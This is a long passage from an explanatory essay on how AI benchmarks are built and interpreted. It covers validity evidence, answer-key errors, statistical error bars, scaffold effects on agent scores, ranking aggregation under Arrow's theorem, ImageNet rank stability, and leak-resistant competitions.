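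Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not depend on things the test isn't meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding by Razeghi and others that scores on some maths tests rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. A child who could add 24 and 18 but not 23 and 19, because she had seen 24 more often, would not have learned addition. Answer formats can cause a similar problem. If a model solves a logic puzzle but loses the point for putting the answer in the wrong layout, the score partly measures how well the model follows layout rules. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks used structured formats, such as JSON, for at least some answers.

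It can be hard to separate a model's reasoning ability from the knowledge it draws on. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems when Chandra and colleagues cut off its web search. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so the researchers concluded that the model had memorised large parts of the literature. That may not matter to a physicist who just wants answers, but it matters to anyone assessing how well the model reasons, because the pass rate doesn't distinguish answers it remembered from answers it derived.

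### The assumptions behind a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka put the step from a score to a scientific claim into one line of logic:

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

*M*(*F*) stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for additional assumptions and *I* for the inference somebody wants to draw. The inference follows from the scores and the assumptions together, but usually not from the scores alone. In the medical test, *M*(*F*) is 840 answers matching the key for model A and 820 for model B. To infer that model A knows more medicine, a reader has to assume that the questions cover medicine, that the key is right and that neither model had seen the questions before, among other things.

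Even a modest inference needs assumptions. Let a test have *n* questions *x*ᵢ with correct answers *y*ᵢ, and let ℓ be 0 when the answer of model *f* is right and 1 when it is wrong. The model's average error on the test is

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

which for model A is 160/1,000, or 0.16. What people want to know is *R*(*f*), the average error the model would make on an endless supply of new questions of the same kind. The first number is a sound estimate of the second if the model was built without using the test questions, if the questions are independent draws from a single source, and if there are enough of them.

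Real tests break these conditions in ordinary ways. The physics test contained a set of linked problems, and an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in the set that carried through to the later ones. This is largely why it solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without. It lost several points to one error, so the problems were not independent, and the lower score with search does not show that web access makes GLM worse at physics.

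Bigger claims need assumptions that statistics can't supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers competed to predict events in young people's lives. All the models did badly, and some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. They could infer that from the scores only after ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as too small a sample or missing information about the families.

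Measurement theorists are divided between two main accounts of validity. On the first, validity is a property of the test, which is valid if, for example, the attribute it is meant to measure causes the scores. On the second, which Freiesleben and Zezulka prefer, validity is a property of a particular interpretation of the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues take much the same view and quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

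For anyone who did not build the test, this second account is more useful, because it leaves room to narrow a claim until the evidence supports it. Salaudeen and colleagues object to throwing a benchmark away because it fails to measure reasoning. Their main case is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. How much evidence someone needs depends on what they want to say about a high scorer:

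- To claim that the model answers such questions accurately, they need to show that GPQA covers the three subjects well and that the result holds in other settings. The questions come from experts, which helps, but the choice of experts may have left topics out.
- To claim that it would do well in PhD qualifying exams, they need data showing that GPQA scores predict exam results.
- To claim that it has a general ability to reason, they need a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to things people can observe. Psychologists have drawn up such maps for human intelligence, though they still argue about them. AI researchers have no agreed map.

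The narrowest claim is the safest but the least interesting. Few people care about a model's score on multiple-choice science questions for its own sake, so it is always tempting to make a broader claim without collecting the evidence for it.

### What 445 benchmarks report about themselves

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers supply such evidence. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then removed articles that did not test what language models can do, reported no results, or needed audio or video. The researchers compared its decisions with human ones on 50 articles and judged the agreement good.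 Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

A reviewer then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, from how its makers defined the thing they were measuring to how they interpreted the scores. The main results were:

| What the reviewers recorded | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Makers defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
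| Makers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Makers compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Makers compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Makers compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Exact match with the key was the only metric | 40.7% |
| Makers used only items that were readily available | 12.3% |
| Makers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

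Of the definitions that makers gave, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept, such as harmlessness, has many possible definitions or no clear one. Across all the benchmarks, that works out to about 41% with a widely accepted definition, 37% with a contested one and 22% with none. The press release says, less precisely, that around half of the benchmarks aimed at abstract ideas without clearly defining them. Having no definition is worse than having a contested one, which can still be clear and lets readers who reject it know what they are rejecting.

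The figure of 53.4% is the share of makers who offered some support for their benchmark's validity, such as that its tasks came from real programming work, which doesn't establish that their benchmarks are valid. Some of the other makers may have built good tests without explaining why they were good, but their papers give readers no reason to infer the ability from the score. And 84% of makers report no uncertainty, so readers can't tell from their papers whether a small gap between two models is more than luck.

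To check the review's reliability, two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers. Their agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the review's percentages are approximate. Still, the shares of papers reporting comparisons with people or statistical tests are so low that moderate disagreement between reviewers would not change the overall findings much. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers care about most, and these could be better or worse than the ones in the conference papers.

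Bean and colleagues applied their own recommendations to GSM8K and concluded that it is a generally valid test of grade-school maths questions, but that anyone who reads it as a test of logical reasoning needs to explain the connection. They credit its makers with writing the problems from scratch, stating that these involve basic arithmetic, and noting that their difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They would have liked separate measures of those two skills, and a built-in check of the arithmetic so that a model doesn't lose points for bad multiplication when the test is about reasoning. They also fault the makers for not keeping some questions secret, because models later did markedly worse on new questions of the same type, probably owing to contamination.

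Wallach and colleagues report that a common objection to this extra work is that current tests "kind of work and everyone uses them". That may be enough for choosing between two training methods. They reply that people now use these systems in far more settings, where misreading a score does more damage. They also say the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes, which seems a better answer than asking every benchmark to meet the same checklist.

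### Whose mistakes and whose knowledge

A test maker who follows every recommendation will still have to make value judgements. In the test for demeaning text, adding up the counts gives a comparison to a disease the same weight as a comparison to an object. Someone could give the first a weight of 3, but would then have to justify that number. If the company blocks every answer with a high count, it may also block answers to people from the groups such text demeans who want help writing about their own lives. Wallach and colleagues count such consequences as part of a measure's validity. Other theorists would call them a separate question about how people use the measure.

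In weather forecasting, how a benchmark weighs errors matters even though nobody disputes the facts. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine WeatherBench, where models compete to predict global weather. They argue that policymakers can use its scores to choose a forecasting model only if the scores reflect the consequences of the decisions that depend on the forecasts. Two models could have the same average temperature error, for example, while one makes its worst mistakes on the hottest days. A city that opens cooling centres during heatwaves should avoid that model, but could not identify it from the average error.

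The choice of questions decides whose knowledge a test covers. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers behind 30 leading benchmarks and analysed the data of 20. They linked the people, places and events in the questions and answers to Wikidata, a public database, and looked up their gender, occupation, religion or location. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, 56% of the locations they retrieved were in the United States. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religious labels in 14 of the 15 datasets that had enough labels to count. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his" and only 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

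People had written or labelled items for 29 of the 30 benchmarks, but the papers for 17 of these gave no demographic information about those people, and no paper gave their age, gender or ethnicity. Annotators' backgrounds can influence the labels they choose, as Kraft and colleagues note from earlier research, so this omission matters most where the right answer depends on social convention. All but one of the benchmarks were in English only, and fewer than half of the papers mentioned this. A score on an English-only benchmark measures performance only in English, whatever the benchmark is called. The makers' affiliations clustered in North American universities, institutes and companies, but Kraft and colleagues had too little information about annotators to test whether the makers' backgrounds had caused the skews.

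How much a skew harms validity depends on what the score is used to claim. DROP, a test of reading and counting, draws on passages about American football and history, and nearly all the people in the football passages are men. That is a small problem for the claim that a model can add up the points in a match report, but a large one for the claim that it can read and reason about text in general. Kraft and colleagues' results show that a high score on the tests they studied gives little assurance about a model's knowledge of Kenya. They don't show that models know less about Kenya than about Kansas, because the study measured what the datasets contain, not how models perform.

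Benchmark designers also have to decide what a fair sample would be. They could match the world's population, the users of a particular product, or the questions those users type. If most users of a search engine are American, the last two would produce a test that resembles BoolQ. Kraft and colleagues judge representation against inequalities of power, so they count the under-representation of women and of non-Western places as bias. A company that wants to please its present customers might choose differently, and no fact about the models can settle which choice is right.

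### When the answer key is wrong

A calculation has one right answer, so the makers of a maths or physics test seem to avoid these arguments, but somebody still has to find that answer. For the physics test, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems whose solutions were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. The specialists mostly took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. To avoid arguments about whether two formulas were equivalent, the organisers added specific values to the questions so that each answer was a number or a list of numbers.

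The evaluators at first thought that Astra had failed several problems besides the one it was finally marked wrong on. When they went back to the specialists who had written the solutions, they found subtle errors in those solutions. Once the specialists corrected them, the solutions agreed with Astra's answers in every case.

Without that check, the test would have penalised the agent for being more accurate than its examiners. If five of the 50 answers in the key had stayed wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 90%, and a rival that repeated the examiners' mistakes could have beaten it. Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key also introduces a bias, because it can raise a score but never lower it. This bias is probably small here, because two wrong calculations rarely produce the same unguessable number unless they contain the same mistake.

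The questions also had flaws. Two did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the final marking accepts any convention that the agents chose. The only problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution involves some play on the terms of the question. They kept it because researchers sometimes have to make sense of slightly imprecise data. Astra's one lost point may therefore reflect the question's flaws as much as the agent's ability.

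Physicists could settle the disputes over the key by redoing the calculation, but no calculation can settle a disagreement between a sociolinguist and a member of the group concerned about whether a sentence is demeaning. The answer key for such a test records whose judgement prevailed, so a model's answer that differs from the key may be mistaken or may match the judgement that was rejected.

Chandra and colleagues interpret the 98% result cautiously. They ran each agent only once under each condition, and they claim only that the best agents can do the concrete calculations that theoretical physics requires. They do not claim that the agents are good physicists overall, because physicists also build theories and decide which questions are worth asking. In their experience, agents still choose poor problems and are slow to change direction when one proves too hard, though the researchers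 could not quantify this. Their test does not measure either tendency, because they chose the problems themselves.

### Do scores show only skill at taking tests?

Despite all these faults, scores can reveal more than how good a system is at tests. The Oxford Internet Institute describes models that did well on primary-school maths questions but failed when somebody changed the numbers or the wording, which suggested that they had memorised patterns. That was a fair conclusion about some models on some tests, but it is now wrong as a general view of AI and mathematics.

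In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the big news in mid-2025 was that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the last few months of 2026, AI systems, or people working closely with them, solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

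Open problems have no answer key for a model to memorise, and nobody designed them to suit a scoring program. Mathematicians cared about them long before language models existed. Solving them is therefore unusually good criterion evidence. It shows that the systems have real mathematical ability, whatever flaws the earlier tests had.

Experts have also looked at how the systems reached their results. When OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October 2026, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in two of them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions "deeply creative" and said that the two problems could hardly have been further apart. The model had borrowed a published human idea, but Sauer remarks that mathematicians also apply the same few tricks again and again, and much of the skill is seeing that a trick works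 somewhere unexpected.

This is stronger evidence that AI systems have the ability than that any particular benchmark measures it. The systems that solved the famous problems were often internal, and some had a great deal of human help. Nobody has shown that a model that scores two points higher on MATH solves more open problems. Success rates on open problems also depend on which problems are on the list. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, whereas the company had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The rate also depends on what counts as solved, since the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases in another 27%.

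Computer-checked proofs have a similar problem. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, fully certified 42% of the results. The check shows that each proof proves its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original mathematical problem. This is again the step from background concept to systematised concept. In mathematics that step is usually short, and experts can agree when someone has made it correctly.

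It is hard to infer from a test score that a system is safe or fair, and strong results in other areas, such as mathematics, are no evidence of either. One proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that a system can produce one, with whatever help it had, but even a million harmless answers don't show that a system is safe, because safety depends on what it will do in situations nobody has tried. People also disagree about what fairness requires, so they may reach opposite verdicts on the same behaviour.

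Evaluators of such qualities have to find weaker outside checks. Demeaning text is known to be a common source of user complaints, so Wallach and colleagues suggest checking whether a measure of it is related to those complaints. If it isn't, something is wrong with the definition or the instrument. The check is worth making, but it will miss people who stopped using the chatbot without complaining, and people who are demeaned by its answers but never used it.

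## From scores to rankings: what a comparison can show

A score can be useful for comparing two systems even if it doesn't measure the ability it's named after. A hospital choosing between models A and B may not mind that nobody can say exactly what 84% on the medical test means, as long as A is better than B at answering such questions. That is a weaker claim than "A knows more medicine", but the two models' scores alone don't establish it.

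### Running the same test in different ways

Two laboratories that report scores on the same benchmark have often run it differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently of their developers, described these differences in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025). One of its examples is GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Each question has four options, so testers have little to decide apart from the wording of the prompt and the model's settings. Yet the four testing programs Epoch examined all use different wording, and their default temperatures, which control how much chance affects a model's choice of words, range from 0 to 1.

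When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. But runs with identical settings varied about as much, so the prompt may have made no difference. Developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond also match those of independent testers. On simple tests like this one, the prompt's wording seems to matter little for current models, though it mattered more for older ones.

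Agents, which carry out tasks such as fixing a bug, are harder to test fairly because testers also have to choose a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls when it stops. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Epoch reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a similar case on a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. That difference of 9.5 points is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real advances in models.

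The scaffold's effect on scores may shrink as models improve. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Opus 4 and 4.5. The range probably narrowed partly because the newer models had solved most of the problems, leaving less room for a scaffold to help. On the harder test, Opus 4.5 still gained 9.5 points from a change of scaffold. Scaffolds also differ in how much text they feed the model. In one comparison that *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites, two scaffolds produced scores 5.7 points apart, and one used about 65 times as much text as the other.

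Some differences in scores come from technical faults. Testers often reach an open model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch's scores varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests, which Epoch counted as failures in this experiment. On one host, the setting for how hard the model should reason did not get through, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reports that its model's score on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model.

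Machine learning had this problem before language models. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that settings researchers often left out of their papers could shift a translation system's score on the BLEU metric by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, 0.14 points separated first place from second.

Testers should choose what to hold fixed based on what they want to compare. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. A programmer who will use the whole product needs the second kind of test. A standard scaffold gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit one model better than another.

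Changing the scaffold alters model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models matched under different scaffolds, with 1 as a perfect match. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, and 0.151 on a test of using websites, though the second figure is very uncertain. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that rankings are stable overall and suggests this is because engineers can rarely build a scaffold good enough to lift a weak model above a much stronger one. Both findings can hold if changing the scaffold often reorders models with similar scores but rarely reorders those with very different scores.

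### How much of the lead is luck

Even if the testers ran A and B in exactly the same way, A's lead of 2 points could come from which questions happened to be on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. For a score *p* on *n* questions marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is

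√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is 1.16 points for A's score and 1.21 for B's. If the two models had taken independent samples of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.16² + 1.21²), or 1.68 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the result would be compatible with anything from a 5.3-point lead for A to a 1.3-point lead for B.

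That margin is too wide for the actual test, because A and B answered the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap may hardly change. The gap depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose A alone was right on 60 questions and B alone on 40. The standard error of the gap is then

√((0.10 − 0.02²)/1,000)

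where 0.10 is the share of questions on which only one model was right and 0.02 is the gap. The result is 1.0 point, with a margin just under 2 points, so A's lead barely stands out from chance. If A alone had been right on 110 questions and B alone on 90, the margin would be 2.8 points and the lead could easily be luck.

The leaderboard shows 84% and 82% in both cases. A reader needs the question-by-question results to tell the two cases apart, or at least the standard error of the paired difference, which Miller asks developers to publish. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can let testers detect differences several times smaller than they could without it. Pairing needs no extra testing when both models have already answered the same questions.

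Adding questions also helps, but slowly. Miller gives the number needed as

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *v*/*δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest gap the testers want to detect and *v* is the variance of the difference between the models on a single question. The two numbers in brackets correspond to a 5% risk of finding a gap that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Because *δ* is squared, halving the detectable gap takes four times as many questions. With *v* at 1/9, a test needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points and nearly 3,900 to detect a gap of 1.5 points. If A and B disagreed on 100 questions in every thousand, the medical test would need almost 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2 points.

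Many tests are much smaller than that. For a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, Miller calculates that the smallest detectable gap is 13.2 points under plausible assumptions. Asking every question ten times reduces it to 7.5, because repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions are on the test. An experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used only 15 tasks from tau-bench. One model solved up to four fewer tasks when the scaffold changed. But another model solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a rerun with the same settings, so luck could explain a good part of the scaffold effect too.

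A large test can also contain less information than its size suggests. DROP's 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in the results of some Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

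Sorting the scores creates a further bias, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse. Suppose ten equally good models, each with a true score of 82%, take independent samples of 1,000 questions. The best of the ten will score about 84% on average, by luck. A's 84% might be an accurate estimate if A were the only model tested, but as the top score among many it is probably too high. The error bar on a single model's score doesn't account for this.

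### When several tests disagree

Most developers report results on many tests, and somebody has to combine them to name a winner. Take two models, C and D, with these scores:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean | Tests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 65 | 66.7 | 2 |

C has the higher mean score, but D wins on most tests. Neither ranking method is a mistake. In an average, one big win can outweigh two small losses, while a count of wins doesn't reflect their size. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that averaging can also give a model a low rank because it does badly on just one of the tests.

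Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare the problem to an election, with tests as voters and models as candidates. Averaging scores is like letting voters say how strongly they prefer a candidate, which works only if they all use the same scale. To show how fragile averaging is, they imagine replacing part of a test's answer key with random answers. If only a share *α* of the key for Test 1 remained intact, C would still be expected to beat D on that test, but its lead would shrink from 20 points to 20*α*. C's overall lead would then be 20*α* − 10, so D would win overall once more than half of the key was random, even though the expected order on each test had not changed.

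Some benchmarks avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the models on each test. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, ranks a model by how often it beats the others. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, here called P, Q and R, which a fourth model, S, later joins:

| Number of tests | Order at first | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
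| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie with ten wins each. Then S joins and loses to Q on all nine tests but to P on only six. Q now has 19 wins and P has 16, so Q comes first, although nothing about P or Q has changed and P still beats Q on six of the nine tests.

Comparing the original models two at a time doesn't produce a winner either. P beats Q on six tests, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so each model wins one comparison and loses one.

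In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such problems. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, a rule that combines the rankings on three or more tests, for three or more models, cannot meet all of these conditions:

- No single test always decides the result.
- If every test puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.
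- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

Counting wins breaks the third condition, as the arrival of S showed.

Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in practice, so Zhang and Hardt looked at real benchmarks. For eleven benchmarks that rank models by counting wins, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would most disturb their order. On more than half of these benchmarks, one or more leading models moved by at least half the length of the list. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they searched for the most disruptive mix of random answers. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tests, the easier it was to disturb the overall ranking. On OpenLLM, a public leaderboard with very varied tests, the worst case reversed 54% of pairs of models. On SuperGLUE, whose tests are more alike,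 it reversed 12%.

These figures exaggerate how unstable a leaderboard is in normal use, because Zhang and Hardt were looking for the worst case and allowed nearly all of a test's answers to become random, which amounts to dropping the test. When at least half of every answer key had to stay intact, the worst case reversed only 13% of the OpenLLM pairs. Zhang and Hardt also observed the trade-off between variety and stability only in the benchmarks they studied; Arrow did not prove it. Still, it is a problem for anyone who wants to broaden evaluation by adding different kinds of tests and then publish one ranking, because the more the new tests reveal that the old ones missed, the more the ranking will depend on the method used to combine the results.

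### Hardt's defence of competitive benchmarking

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote that analysis, is also the main defender of competitive benchmarks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he defends them on the grounds that models often keep the same ranking from one dataset to another even when their accuracy changes. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

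A researcher may need only the ranking. To choose which of two network designs to develop further, they have to know which is better, but not exactly how good either one is. If the design that does better on one set of pictures usually does better on others too, thousands of researchers can each adopt the current winner, improve it and make real progress, even if every score they publish is too high. Competition helps because it gives them a reason to try many ideas and a quick way to drop the ones that don't work.

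But researchers had been choosing models by their ImageNet scores for years. Their methods might have come to fit the quirks of the test images, in which case much of the apparent progress would not be real.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test. They collected 10,000 pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and chose pictures that people had uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran image-recognition programs from the previous decade on both sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which wiped out about five years of progress, but the order of the programs hardly changed:

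| Program | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

To find out why accuracy fell, Recht and colleagues split the change in a program's error rate into three parts:

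*L*ₛ − *L*ₛ′ = (*L*ₛ − *L*_D) + (*L*_D − *L*_D′) + (*L*_D′ − *L*ₛ′)

*L*ₛ and *L*ₛ′ are the program's error rates on the old and new tests. *L*_D and *L*_D′ are the error rates it would have on unlimited pictures like those in each test. The first bracket is the effect of tuning programs to the old test, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two kinds of picture, and the third is the effect of chance.

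With 10,000 pictures, chance could account for about 1 point of the drop in accuracy. The newest programs tended to lose slightly less than older ones, though tuning to the old test should have hurt them most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. New accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their new pictures, the programs scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

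They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, where each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new one. Liao and colleagues list similar findings for MNIST, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 Kaggle competitions, though most of this evidence comes from classification tasks.

Hardt describes an even harder test of the idea. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web pictures, designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

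This is strong evidence that ImageNet's ranking didn't just depend on which pictures were in its test. But the evidence is weakest at the top of the table, where the competition took place. The order held almost perfectly across programs whose accuracy ranged from 35% to 83%. However, PNASNet and NASNet, which were less than half a percentage point apart on the old test, swapped places on the new one, where their rounded accuracy was the same. Researchers could rely on ImageNet to show that NASNet was better than AlexNet, but not to determine which program held the record in a given month.

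### Do rankings of language models hold up?

Everyone who entered the ImageNet competition had the same training pictures, but developers of language models train them on huge and mostly secret collections of text. This matters for Hardt's argument because one model may have been trained far more than another on questions like those in the test. Hardt compares them to two students, the weaker of whom crams for the exam and gets the better mark.

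*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this disturbs the rankings. It ran 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks ordered about three pairs in four the same way on average. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55.

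The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it on that benchmark. Average agreement rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and rose to 0.84 for the two mathematics tests. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from unequal preparation.

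Extra training changes what the test measures. The new ranking shows which model would be best after training for a task, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt one. But a hospital that will use a model as sold needs to know how it performs without the training. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting results with and without it. None of their models had more than 14 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and they note that some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models. Many benchmarks also lack practice questions, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that achieves similar agreement without them.

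The order of nearly tied models remains unreliable. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks using only questions that didn't seem to favour any one family of models, such as those from a single developer. The full rankings hardly changed (τ of at least 0.900). But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within 1 point of each other changed places. Far fewer did so with random selections of similar questions, so the shorter test doesn't fully explain the reversals. As with ImageNet, the ranking separated strong models from weak ones well but didn't reliably identify the best of the leading models.

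Hardt says that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to rankings that combine many language-model tests. He also doubts that models can take over marking as they surpass human experts, because they are biased in their own favour. When a new model is at least as good as the one judging it, he writes, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

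### Competitions with a deadline

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, propose giving up permanent tests. They argue that people mainly want to know whether a model can solve problems it has never seen, and that a published test soon stops being new to models that train on the internet. Even a secret test is at risk once testers send its questions to a company's servers, because the testers have to trust the company not to keep the questions. They would therefore treat a test as compromised as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet.

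A competition avoids this by giving all entrants the same new problems at the same time. In the safest designs, the answers don't yet exist when entries close. For the CAFA 5 challenge, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize organisers freeze entries for three months, then test them on software problems reported in the meantime. Organisers can also run entries on computers with no internet connection. These measures restore the secret data and independent scoring of the DARPA and Netflix contests.

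The drawback is that nobody can repeat the test later on equal terms. Sculley and colleagues openly accept this, preferring a leak-free result to a reproducible one. This gives up some procedural objectivity, because a sceptic in another laboratory can't rerun the comparison. Researchers also can't fairly add a model released a year later to the old ranking.

Most of the researchers behind this proposal work at Kaggle, which runs such competitions. Kaggle belongs to Google, which develops some of the models that need testing. But the researchers are frank about Kaggle's failures. In one contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the time stamps on them, so contestants could work out the answers from the times. Sculley and colleagues argue that with thousands of people looking for an advantage,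 somebody soon finds and reports a leak like this. They also cite a contest on the stability of mRNA vaccines, where entrants beat the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks. The winning methods also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest.

Competitions of this kind seem to be the best available protection against leaked answers, but they don't solve the other problems of comparison. The winner's curse gets worse as more teams enter, and the organisers still have to choose a metric. The most secure format also requires entrants to hand over a working copy of their model, which companies that sell online access to their models may refuse to do.

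### What a stable order leaves open

A stable ranking of models shows that a test is measuring some real and lasting difference between them, but that difference may not be in the ability the test is named after. Suppose a teacher ranks all the children in a primary school by height. Measuring them again with a stretched tape will give the same order, even though every reading is wrong. The ranking will also predict reading ability fairly well, because the taller children are mostly older, but it is still a ranking of height.

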